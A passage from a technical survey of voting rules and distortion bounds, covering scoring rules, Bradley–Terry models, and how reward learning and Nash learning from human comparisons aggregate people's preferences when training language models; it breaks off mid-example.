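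With three options, the Borda count is the right rule for every symmetric distribution, but with more options the right scores depend on the distribution's shape. For seven options and a normal distribution, the top four positions earn 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 points on a scale from 1 to −1, while Borda awards 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The scores for the normal distribution are further apart at the ends of the ballot because most of its values lie close together in the middle.

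Pivato also calculates how many people are enough for a planner who averages noisy reports of utility without knowing anyone's unit. In the example, utilities lie between −9 and 9 and their average square is at most 25, the unit factors have a variance of 1, and the errors in the reports have a variance of 5. The planner wants a 99 per cent chance of coming within 0.2 of the greatest average. A population of

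8 × (25 × 1 + 5) / (0.01 × 0.2²) = 600,000

is large enough. This figure applies to reported utilities, and the number needed for rankings depends on the distribution.

It is easier to come close to the optimum than to find it exactly. Pivato (2016) shows in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* that the probability of selecting the exact optimum also approaches 1 as the population grows, if the best option's average utility stays ahead of the next best by some fixed amount. Simulations that draw every option's utilities uniformly from 0 to 1 do not meet this condition, because all the averages approach 1/2 and the choice of winner hardly affects average utility.

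### When the planner does not know the distribution

With two options, the planner does not need to know the distribution. Let h be the expected utility of a voter's preferred option and l that of the other. If k of n voters prefer x to y, the expected totals are kh + (n − k)l for x and (n − k)h + kl for y. Since h ≥ l, the majority winner's expected total is at least as large as the other option's. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that majority rule also maximises the expected ratio between the winner's total and the greatest total.

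With more options, they prove that no single rule does well for every distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. For example, C is the best choice under the distribution with mostly good options, but it has only 15 per cent of A's expected total under the one with few good options. With enough voters and options, there are ballots and a pair of distributions for which no choice achieves even a small fixed fraction of the best expected total under both.

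Their binomial voting rule needs no information about the distribution. With m options, it gives a voter's k-th choice a score proportional to the chance of getting at least k heads in m tosses of a fair coin. For four options, the scores are 15, 11, 5 and 1, with the largest drop between the second and third choices. For three options, they are 7, 4 and 1. These are equally spaced, so the rule agrees with Borda and selects A in the three-voter election.

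Coin tosses are relevant because each option has an even chance of being worth more to a voter than the median of the distribution. A voter's k-th choice is above the median exactly when at least k options are above it. An option's score divided by 2^m is therefore the expected number of voters who value it above the median.

Binomial voting achieves at least a fraction ν/2 of the best expected total utility, where ν is the median utility. On average, a voter values half of the options above ν, so the expected number of voters who value the winner above ν is at least n/2. The winner's expected total is therefore at least nν/2, while no total can exceed n. For the uniform distribution, the guaranteed fraction is a quarter.

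The guarantee is weak, because a uniformly random choice also meets it: its expected utility is the mean of the distribution, which is never below ν/2. Binomial voting makes better use of the ballots than a random choice, but this bound does not measure how much better. Knowing more about the distribution improves the bound. If all three quartiles are known, a generalised version of the rule guarantees a quarter of their sum, which is 0.375 for the uniform distribution.

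*Optimal Voting* (October 2026) extends the scoring argument to other ways of combining utilities. For Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, the best points for each rank in a large electorate are the expected logarithms of the utilities. With uniform utilities and three options, these are −1/3, −5/6 and −11/6 for first, second and third place. If a large electorate cast the three-voter ballots in the same proportions, A and C would then score equally, even though A leads on expected total utility. If the aim is to help the worst-off voter, the points approach those of the veto rule, which selects the option with the fewest last places.

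The paper also reports simulations with 100 voters and 20 options. No familiar way of assigning points to ranks was close to the best for every distribution and every way of combining utilities. When utilities depended on distances in a simulated space, the best points often followed quite different patterns from those the theory predicts for independent voters. But the Borda count came extremely close to the best when voters and options were spread evenly through a cube.

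### The comparison between people inside the assumption

With uniform utilities, a voter who ranks A first expects to gain 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 if A wins instead of B, and a voter who ranks B first expects to lose 1/2. The planner has therefore assumed that both have the same amount at stake on average. Boutilier and colleagues state openly that their approach requires valid comparisons of utility between people. In other election models, utility differences affect everyone's chance of voting for a candidate in the same way. Pivato objects that such a model "smuggles in" a comparison between people.

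Pivato's own theorem assumes less. People may have very different units, as long as those with one ranking do not have systematically larger units than those with another. This is the condition most likely to fail when a decision threatens a particular group.

Suppose 3,000 residents of a river town vote on flood defences. Plan A is cheap but leaves a low-lying district unprotected, plan B protects it fully at a high cost to everyone, and plan C protects it partly. The 2,000 residents on higher ground rank A above C above B, and the 1,000 in the district rank B above C above A. The table gives the expected totals if utilities are uniformly distributed, from 0 to 1 for most people and from 0 to 10 for those with ten times as much at stake.

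| Who has ten times as much at stake | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | **1,750** | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| A third of the residents in each area | **7,000** | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Everyone in the low-lying district | 4,000 | **8,000** | 6,000 |

The Borda count selects A every time. When the high stakes are spread evenly over both areas, they multiply all three totals by 4 and A is still the best choice. When they are concentrated in the district, A has only half of B's expected total. This mistake would be more certain in a larger town with the same proportions, because chance variation between voters would be less likely to reverse it.

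Pivato explains that a majority prefers A to B when the median voter gains from A, while A has the greater total utility when the mean gain is positive. If the median and mean gains have the same sign for every pair of options, a Condorcet winner exists and is also the utilitarian optimum. Majority rule fails in the river town too, because the median resident gains from A but the district's expected losses of 5 each outweigh the other residents' expected gains of 0.5.

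A planner who knew about the district's higher stakes could multiply its residents' points by 10, and B would win. Pivato cites a result by the economists Azrieli and Kim that supports such weights. They found that, for two options, the best rule that gives voters no reason to lie is a weighted majority, with weights that depend on each voter's expected utilities. But the planner would need evidence about the stakes from outside the ballots, and residents of both areas would have a reason to exaggerate their stakes.

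### What invented utilities can show

Simulations can show how a rule performs if utilities follow a given distribution, and whether its advantage depends on one convenient assumption. The Borda count's advantage over plurality is fairly robust, since it appears both with uniform utilities and in several spatial models.

Simulations with invented utilities cannot show that real voters' utilities follow the assumed distribution, and ballots often cannot test this either. Any distribution that treats the options alike makes all rankings equally likely. Electorates with uniform utilities, few good options or mostly good options would therefore produce the same mix of ballots, apart from chance, even though the best winner may differ. If some rankings were more common than others, we could reject the assumption that the options are alike. But Pivato's model allows any mix of rankings, so we still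 could not infer the distribution of utilities from the ballots.

Efficiency figures also depend on how the researcher compares utility between people. With two options, majority rule achieves 82 per cent of the possible improvement on Weber's measure and 100 per cent on Merrill's. Weber let voters differ in how much they cared, while Merrill first normalised each voter's utilities, so every voter had the same gap between the two options and the majority winner always had the greatest total.

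The joke ratings came from real people, but adding them up assumes that a rating of 8 means the same amount of enjoyment for everyone. The stakes were also low. For more important decisions, Boutilier and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution by asking people about lotteries or studying their past choices, then using the estimate to set the points for ranked ballots. The lottery answers could show how far apart a typical voter's first and second choices are, but the planner would still have to decide how one person's unit of utility compares with another's.

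## Learning from noisy comparisons by many people

If people choose less consistently when two options are close in value, how often they pick each one can reveal something that a ranked ballot omits. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, describes this with a formula. A person chooses x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

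The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0. The positive number β is the sharpness of the person's choices. If β is close to 0, the person picks each option about half the time, and if β is very large, the person almost always picks the option with the greater utility. When β is 5, people choose the better option 62 per cent of the time if the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99.3 per cent of the time if they differ by 1.

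### What one person's repeated choices reveal

Suppose a person makes the same choice many times, independently, and picks x with frequency p. Solving the formula for the utility difference gives

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The table shows the model's results for the three profiles that produced identical ballots, with a sharpness of 5 for every voter. In the high-stakes row, we divide everyone's utilities by 10 so that none is above 1.

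| Profile | A-first voter picks A over C | A-first voter picks C over B | B-first voter picks B over C | B-first voter picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-C | 98.9% | 62.2% | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| High-C | 62.2% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 98.9% |
| High-stakes | 61.1% | 51.2% | 98.9% | 62.2% |

All three rows differ, so repeated choices can distinguish the profiles. They can also distinguish the low-C profile from the high-stakes profile, which answers about lotteries could not do. But this works only if we assume all voters have the same sharpness.

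The method depends on people's mistakes. As β grows, every percentage in the table approaches 100, and the choices reveal only the ranking.

Datasets rarely contain enough choices by one person to use the method. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

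### Why pooling single comparisons fails

Pooling one choice from each of many people does not solve the problem, even if everyone has the same known sharpness. Suppose the sharpness is 5. About 20 per cent of people (more exactly, 19.9 per cent) value a at 1 and b at 0. The rest value a at 0 and b at 0.1. People in the minority choose a 99.3 per cent of the time, and people in the majority choose a 37.8 per cent of the time. The overall share of choices for a is

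0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50.

The options tie, although the average utility is about 0.20 for a and 0.08 for b.

The tie occurs because the logistic curve flattens as the utility difference grows. The minority's utility difference is ten times as large as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing the preferred option only four times as far from 50 per cent (49.3 percentage points against 12.2). Four people with a faint preference for b therefore cancel out one person with a strong preference for a.

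Other populations produce the same data:

| Population | Share of choices for a | Average utility of a | Average utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% strongly prefer a, 80% slightly prefer b | 50% | **0.20** | 0.08 |
| 20% strongly prefer b, 80% slightly prefer a | 50% | 0.08 | **0.20** |
| Everyone values both options at 0.1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Asking more people would only confirm that a wins 50 per cent of the comparisons. Aiyer and Shao point out that the win rate can also favour the option with the lower average utility. If the majority valued b at 0.11 instead of 0.1, a would win only 49 per cent of the comparisons, although its average utility would still be more than twice b's.

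If σ were a straight line, the average of people's choice probabilities would depend only on the average of their utility differences, so the option with the greater average utility would win more than half the time. This is why plurality is nearly optimal when Caragiannis and Procaccia's software agents vote for each option with a probability equal to its utility. Halpern and colleagues note that if σ has any other shape, two populations can have identical win rates but different total utilities.

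### Training a language model on comparisons

Developers of language models pool comparisons in much the same way. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number r. They adjust it until σ(r(y) − r(z)) matches, as closely as possible, how often annotators choose y over z.
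3. They train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that it is equivalent to the standard procedure in the setting they study.

Step 2 fits one reward per answer, as if a single person had made all the choices. Any disagreement between annotators then looks like that person's random error.

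### Why one reward for everyone gives the Borda ranking

With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted rewards rank the answers to a prompt by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random annotator chooses it over an answer drawn at random from those in the comparisons. Drawing the same answer counts as half a win. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who choose y over z. The proof has three steps:

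1. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which means maximising the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. Suppose we raise r(y) slightly. Each comparison that y wins against z increases the sum at the rate 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)), and each one that y loses reduces it at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)). The average effect of a comparison with z is P(y, z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)).
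2. At the best fit, small changes to r(y) bring no improvement, so these effects average out to zero over all the answers z. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) must therefore equal the average of P(y, z), which is y's Borda score.
3. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers z. By step 2, y's Borda score is f(r(y)). Since f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, the answer with the higher Borda score also has the higher reward.

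Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929.

If we fit rewards to error-free labels from the three-voter election, with every pair equally common, we get 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. C's reward is halfway between the other two whether the voters value C at 0.1 or 0.9.

Borda scores also depend on which other answers are compared. Suppose we add D and E, two slightly worse versions of C, and every voter places them immediately below C. C now has 9 Borda points and A has 8, so C wins. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases can affect the rewards.

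The proof assumes that each answer can have any reward, independently of the others. In practice, a reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so changing one answer's reward also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models that add up weighted features. They prove that the best-fitting model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which the Borda count never does.

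### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure how much average utility pooled comparisons can lose. In their model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same sharpness β, but people may otherwise disagree in any way. Each person makes one comparison, and there is no limit on the number of people. They prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

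K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there may be many options. For β = 5, K is about 2.53. The proof extends the tied example to m options:

1. A minority values one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values the special option at 0 and each of the others at a small number ε.
2. We choose the size of the minority so that the special option wins exactly half its comparisons. The other options also tie with one another, since everyone values them equally.
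3. The data then look like a series of fair coin tosses, whichever option is special. Every method must give at least one option a probability of 1/m or less, and that option may be the special one.
4. If m is large, the method therefore almost always selects an ordinary option. With β = 5, the special option's average utility is 2.48 times as large when ε is 0.1, and the ratio approaches 2.53 as ε approaches 0.

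More accurate choices make the worst case worse, because they reveal less about strength of preference:

| Sharpness | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 | Unavoidable loss K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. It is much better than the guarantees for error-free rankings, which grow with the number of options. A large ratio can also correspond to a small difference. In the tied example, the averages of 0.20 and 0.08 differ by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

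### Why Nash learning achieves the best guarantee

An option that wins at least half its comparisons with every other option never loses more than a factor of K. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues replace the curve σ with straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − 1/2. For any person,

(chance of choosing x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × u(x) − s × u(y).

There are two cases to check:

- If the person likes x at least as much as y, the curve lies on or below its tangent at 0. The left side is therefore at most (β/4) × (u(x) − u(y)), and s is never larger than β/4.
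- If the person prefers y, the curve lies on or below the straight line joining its values at −β and 0. The left side is therefore at most s × (u(x) − u(y)), and replacing s by β/4 in front of u(x) can only increase this.

With β = 5, the right side is 1.25u(x) − 0.493u(y). Unlike the curve, this expression is linear, so we can average it over everybody:

(win rate of x over y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of x) − 0.493 × (average utility of y).

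If x wins at least half the time, the left side is not negative, so the average utility of y is at most K = 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times that of x.

Often no option wins at least half its comparisons with every other option, but there is always a lottery over the options that does. A maximal lottery is one whose draws win at least half the time, on average, against draws from any other lottery. One can show that it exists by considering a game in which two players each name an option, and the win rate between those options sets each player's chance of winning. Because the game treats both players alike, a theorem of von Neumann's implies that each has a random strategy that does not lose on average, and this strategy is a maximal lottery. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two to one, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3. The averaged inequality also applies to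 lotteries, so a maximal lottery is always within a factor of K of the optimum.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train the model, often against versions of itself, to give answers that win at least half the time against those of any other permitted model. They do this without giving each answer a reward. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of this game, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy.

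Standard reward learning has a weaker guarantee because it favours the Borda winner, which can lose head to head to a much better option. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda winner's worst-case loss is at least about β when β is large, and never more than K². Alipour and Goyal have since lowered the upper limit to 2K. When the sharpness β is 5, the worst-case loss is between about 3.5 and 5.1, compared with 2.53 for Nash learning.

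### When training has to stay close to the original model

The bounds for the Borda winner assume that training can make a language model give any answer. In practice, the penalty in step 3 keeps it close to its original behaviour, and reward learning can then lose much more. Consider three answers and two groups of people, all with a sharpness of 5:

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
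|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose almost every comparison involving a or b is with c. Against c, b wins 3.6 per cent of the time and a wins 3.2 per cent, so b gets a slightly higher reward than a. This would not matter if the trained model could answer c, which has the highest reward. But if the original model almost never gives c, the penalty may limit the trained model to a and b. Reward learning then favours b, although a has more than six times the average utility of b.

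Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. If the choice of one answer in a comparison may depend on the other, the loss has no upper limit. The guarantee for Nash learning still holds, because its proof compares the chosen lottery only with other permitted lotteries. In the example, Nash learning would favour a, which beats b 71 per cent of the time.

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard fits the same kind of single score to each language model. Gölz and colleagues are therefore concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

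### Full rankings with random errors

Alipour and Goyal extend the analysis to voters who submit whole rankings. They use the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter builds a ranking from the top down, each time choosing one of the remaining options with probability proportional to e^(βu). The order of any two options in the ranking then follows the Bradley–Terry model.

| Rule | Worst-case loss with many voters and m options |
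|---|---|
| Borda | At most 2K |
| Copeland | At most 2K |
| Plurality | At least about m/2 or e^β/2, whichever is smaller |
| Plurality Veto | At least (β ln m)/6 |
| A random voter's favourite | At least about m |

Borda has no such guarantee for error-free rankings, because a voter's slightest preference then counts as much as their strongest. Random errors reduce the influence of slight preferences. A voter who hardly distinguishes two options ranks each above the other about half the time, so on average that voter adds little to the difference between the options' Borda scores.

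Plurality does badly because similar options split the vote. Suppose there are 101 options and β is 5. Two per cent of voters value x at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 98 per cent value x at 0 and everything else at 1. The majority's first places are split among 100 options, so each gets about 1 per cent of the total. Option x gets about 1.2 per cent and wins, although every other option has 49 times its average utility. Option x would lose under the Borda count, since most voters rank it near the bottom.

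Lotteries have an advantage even when rankings contain random errors. Alipour and Goyal prove that for large β, any rule that picks a single winner from rounded head-to-head margins can lose a factor of at least about 5β/8, while maximal lotteries lose at most about β/2.

### Guarantees for every group

A good guarantee for the whole population can hide a bad result for a small group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore let a language model give different answers to different groups of users. Developers name the groups in advance, and a user may belong to several.

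Training separately for each group is simple only when the groups don't overlap. A user who belongs to three groups would get three lotteries over answers but can receive only one. The algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues keeps a lottery for each group, combines those of the user's groups into one, and updates them after the user's single comparison. With enough data, no fixed lottery beats the resulting policy noticeably more than half the time within any group. The averaged inequality then applies to each group separately, so the loss in every group is at most about K. The data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but small groups need a larger total sample.

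If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the loss in that group almost disappears. In the tied example, a developer who could identify the people who strongly prefer a would give them a and everyone else b. Average utility would be about 0.28, compared with 0.20 if everyone got a. But if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the factor K is still unavoidable.

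Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured utility with ratings they had set aside. The average loss in the worst-off group was a factor of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The measurement assumes that one step on the rating scale represents the same amount of utility for everyone.

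### Does everyone choose with the same sharpness?

All these guarantees assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same sharpness, β. The shared sharpness provides a common unit of utility. The limits of 0 and 1 do not provide one by themselves, since one person's utilities may span the whole range while another's span a tenth of it. If β is 5 for everyone, a person who picks one option over another 99.3 per cent of the time gains 1 unit from it, and a person who picks it 62 per cent of the time gains 0.1. Using sharpness in this way closely resembles Edgeworth's proposal to count everyone's smallest noticeable improvement equally.

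A person's choices between two options reveal only the product of the person's sharpness and the difference in utility between the options. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example from simulated annotators. If an annotator labels a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time, halving the annotator's sharpness lowers that accuracy to 75 per cent, just as halving the difference in utility would.

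The tied example has the same ambiguity. The majority chose b 62 per cent of the time, which we explained by a sharpness of 5 and a utility difference of 0.1. The same people might care much more about b but choose more erratically, perhaps because they are tired or find the answers hard to read:

| Majority's sharpness | Majority's utility for b | Average utility of a | Average utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
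| 5 | 0.1 | **0.20** | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | **0.80** |

Each person would behave the same way under every row, so we could not identify the true row even from unlimited repeated choices between a and b. Requiring utilities to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, because every row already meets that requirement. In the last row, a method that selects a falls short of the greatest total utility by a factor of 4, which is more than the supposed maximum of 2.53. If the majority chose even more erratically, this factor could be arbitrarily large.

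Erratic choosers also lose influence when everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose half the population values a at 1 and b at 0, and the other half values b at 1 and a at 0, so the total utilities are equal. If a's supporters have a sharpness of 5 and b's supporters have a sharpness of 1, a wins 63 per cent of the comparisons. Similarly, doctors might outweigh patients in comparisons of medical answers because the doctors judge more consistently, even if the patients have more to lose.

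There is evidence that sharpness varies from person to person. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that the slope relating people's choices to the difference between the options varied sixfold across people in a dataset of perceptual comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) cites several studies that support such variation and proposes a reward-learning method that estimates each annotator's sharpness from their characteristics. But the method assumes that all annotators judge the same true reward. If their values differ, a planner again has to decide whether inconsistent choices reflect low sharpness or weak preferences.

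Sharpness can also vary between pairs of options, because some differences are harder to notice. Suppose A is the best answer, but its advantages take effort to check, so it beats B only 51 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent of the time. B has obvious advantages over C and beats it 90 per cent of the time. A wins a majority against both B and C, but if all pairs are equally common, B has the higher average win rate and so gets the higher reward. Xing proves with a similar example that reward learning can choose the wrong answer even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair.

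Fitting a separate model to each person does not remove the assumption. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) combines individual utilities in a weighted sum and sets everyone's sharpness to 1. With equal weights, people who choose more consistently count for more. Unequal weights could correct this, but a planner would need other evidence to set them.

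A planner could instead normalise each person's estimated utilities to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in both sharpness and stakes. In the tied example, each person's preferred option would then have a utility of 1, and b would win by 0.80 to 0.20. If utilities are scaled by assuming equal sharpness, a wins by 0.20 to 0.08, and people's choices are consistent with both scalings.

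## Asking people for more than a ranking

People's choices are consistent with more than one way of scaling their utilities, so a planner who wants the greatest total has to ask for or observe something else. For each richer kind of input, the table shows the source of the two things that a ranking omits.

| Input | Strength of a person's preferences | Common unit between people |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical values for a few options | Partly, from the answers | Assumes that everyone's numbers have the same unit |
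| Marks for strong preferences | Roughly, from the marks | Normalisation |
| Rankings of differences | From the order of the differences | Compares places in people's lists |
| Rankings by public-spirited voters | Through voters' estimates of the average utility | Voters' own judgement |
| One or two comparisons about varied trade-offs | From the answers of the whole population | Normalisation |
| Response times | From the speed of each choice | Assumes that everyone needs equally strong evidence to decide |
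| Predictions | From outside the ballots | Normalisation |
| Scores | From the scores | Assumes that a score means the same for everyone |
| Payments | From the amounts offered | Money |
| Token budgets | From how people spend their tokens | Equal budgets |

### A few numerical questions

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies a planner who has every voter's ranking and can also ask each voter for the numerical values of a few options. In the simplest method, the planner asks each voter for the values of their top q options, counts all other values as 0, and selects the option with the greatest total.

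In the three-voter election, if the planner asks voters only for the utility of their favourite option, the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B in the low-C and high-C profiles, and 2 for A and 10 for B in the high-stakes profile. The planner now finds B when the third voter has more at stake, but still misses C in the high-C profile. Asking for the utilities of each voter's top two options is enough to find the optimum in all three profiles.

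With m options, this method never loses more than a factor of 1 + (m − 1)/q:

1. Let R be the winner's total in the answers. No other option has a greater total in the answers.
2. The voters who answered a question about the optimum x therefore value it at no more than R between them.
3. Every other voter gave values for q options that they rank above x, so they value x at no more than the average of their answers.
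4. Together, these averages come to at most 1/q times the totals of the m − 1 options other than x, which is at most R(m − 1)/q.

The proof does not require normalisation. Without it, a deterministic rule that uses only rankings can fall short of the greatest total utility by any factor, so asking each voter for one number reduces an unlimited loss to a factor of at most m. Amanatidis and colleagues show that no deterministic method with one such question per voter can do better than order m.

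Binary search makes better use of the questions when there are many options. The planner asks for the value of a voter's favourite, then asks about an option halfway down the ranking. If that option is worth at least 1/√m of the favourite, the planner looks further down, and otherwise further up. After finding the last option that meets this cut-off, the planner values every option from second place down to that one at 1/√m of the favourite, and the rest at 0. The maximum loss is a factor of 2√m. With k cut-offs instead of one, it is 2 × m^(1/(k+1)).

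| Questions per voter, with 10,000 options | Maximum loss, asking about the top options | Maximum loss, using binary search |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 | 668 | 200 |
| About 43 | 234 | 20 |

With only 100 options and eight questions, asking about the top options has the better guarantee, a factor of 13 compared with 20. On the order of (log m)² questions, where m is the number of options, keep the loss below a fixed factor however large m is.

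Inaccurate answers weaken the guarantees but don't eliminate them. The same is true of limited differences in people's units. Suppose each person's numbers are between half and twice what they would be on a common scale. The planner may then overestimate the winner's total and underestimate the optimum's, each by up to a factor of 2, so the maximum loss grows by at most a factor of 4. But the planner can't determine from the answers whether people's units are that close.

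Voters may find it easier to say whether one option is at least twice as good as another. Amanatidis and colleagues achieve a similar guarantee with on the order of (log m)² such questions, but only by assuming that each voter's utilities add up to 1. The answers give information about the ratios between a single voter's utilities, but not about the unit those utilities are measured in.

### Strong preferences and ordered differences

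A ranked ballot could let voters mark where their preferences drop sharply. A vegetarian choosing a restaurant might mark the gap between the last place with good vegetarian food and the next one on the list. In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah take a mark to mean that the lower option is worth at most α times as much as the upper one, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose α is 1/2 and voters must mark every such drop. In the low-C profile, voters mark both gaps. In the high-C profile, they mark only the gap between C and their last choice, so the planner can tell the two profiles apart. The high-stakes ballots are still the same as the low-C ballots. Kahng and colleagues normalise each voter's utilities to add up to 1.

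Plurality does better when every voter has a clear favourite. With ten options, the proof limits its loss to a factor of 55 in general, and to about 3.5 if every voter values their favourite at least ten times as much as any other option. The favourite then makes up more than half of each voter's total utility, when it could otherwise make up as little as a tenth.

If the marks are optional, the guarantee is no better than for plain rankings, since voters may leave them all out. If they are compulsory, every deterministic rule can still fall short of the greatest total utility by a factor of order m, and Kahng and colleagues leave open whether any rule keeps the loss to that order. Compulsory marks do not improve the best guarantee for lotteries. Marks are less useful than questions the planner can choose freely, because they compare only options next to each other in a voter's ranking.

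The gains differ when disutility is distance. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) assumes the planner knows how many of each candidate's supporters are much closer to that candidate than to a rival. The best cut-off for "much closer" is a distance ratio of 1 + √2, or about 2.4. With two candidates, this information lowers the maximum loss from 3 to 1.83. With three or more, it lowered the maximum from 5 to 3.35, but Plurality Veto has since achieved 3 using rankings alone.

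Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, supposes that voters can say whether they prefer a to b more strongly than they prefer c to d. Their answers rank the differences between options without measuring them. Each voter's score for an option is the rank of the difference between that option and the voter's last choice, counting up from the smallest difference.

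For an A-first voter in the low-C profile, C's advantage over B is the smallest, A's advantage over C is larger, and A's advantage over B is the largest, so C gets 1 point and A gets 3. In the high-C profile, C's advantage over B is larger than A's advantage over C, so C gets 2 points.

| Profile | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Utilitarian optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-C | **6** | 3 | 3 | A |
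| High-C | **6** | 3 | **6** | C |
| High-stakes | **6** | 3 | 3 | B |

If every voter considers the two steps down the ballot equal, the method gives the same scores as the Borda count. It uses more information than Borda, but it cannot always find the optimum. The voters would give the same answers whether they each valued C at 0.51 or 0.99. C's total would be 1.53 in the first case and 2.97 in the second, while A's would be 2 in both.

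To compare people, Gerasimou assumes that if two people's lists of differences are equally long, the person who places a difference higher feels it more strongly. This is another form of normalisation, applied to places in a list. Someone who cares little about any of the options still has a difference at the top of their list, and is assumed to feel it more strongly than anyone with an equally long list who places it lower.

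### Voters who take others into account

Public-spirited voters can use their own judgement to compare people's utilities in a common unit. They rank options by a mixture of their own utility and the group's average utility, with weight γ on the group's average. In the tied election where b's supporters had 100 units at stake and a's had 1, a's supporters would switch to b if γ were just 2 per cent.

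Flanigan and colleagues limit how much better one option can be than another that some voters rank above it. Suppose everyone has the same γ and utilities are never negative. If a share s of the n voters rank b above a, each of them satisfies

(1 − γ) × uᵢ(b) + γ × W(b)/n ≥ γ × W(a)/n.

Adding this up over those sn voters gives (1 − γ)W(b) + γsW(b) ≥ γsW(a), and therefore

W(a)/W(b) ≤ 1 + (1 − γ)/(γs).

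Suppose γ is 1/2. With two options, the majority winner has s of at least 1/2, so it loses at most a factor of 3. A plurality winner among m options has at least 1/m of the first places, so it loses at most a factor of m + 1. Copeland's winner either beats or ties the optimum head to head, or beats or ties another option that beats or ties the optimum. Applying the factor-of-3 limit twice shows that it loses at most a factor of 9, however many options there are. If γ rises to about 0.62, this factor falls to 5.

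None of these limits requires normalised utilities. Copeland's guarantee still holds, with a larger constant, if up to half the voters have no public spirit. The worst case improves when everyone's public spirit rises equally, but Flanigan and colleagues prove that under any reasonable rule, more public spirit can make the outcome of an individual election worse.

Voters still need to judge how much is at stake for other people, which is the comparison the planner could not make. A planner who can teach voters the average utilities could also pick the best option directly, but Flanigan and colleagues argue that people might regard this as undemocratic, because voters should decide for themselves how much weight to give the common good.

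### Two comparisons, or the best of three

Pooling people's answers to a single comparison between the same two options cannot reveal average utility, but pooling comparisons that cover many different trade-offs sometimes can. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of an option's known features, and they treat each voter's weights as a vector of length 1.

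Each question compares two options whose features differ in some direction. The planner draws the directions at random and records the direction if the voter picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, the average record for one voter points the same way as that voter's arrow. With two features, the average record is 1/π times as long as the arrow, so multiplying the average over all voters by π gives the population's average weights. The planner can use these weights to find the option with the greatest average utility, even if each voter answers only one question.

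In the earlier tied example, a minority with strong preferences balanced a majority with weak ones. Here, the fixed length rules out voters who care little about everything, so a voter with a weak preference between two options must care more about some other combination of features. The planner can learn this by asking other questions. The planner must also be able to find a pair of options for every trade-off, which may be difficult with real chatbot answers.

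One comparison per voter does not reveal how unequally utility is distributed. Suppose one electorate is evenly split between people who want long answers and people who want short ones, and another is evenly split over formality. They answer two questions:

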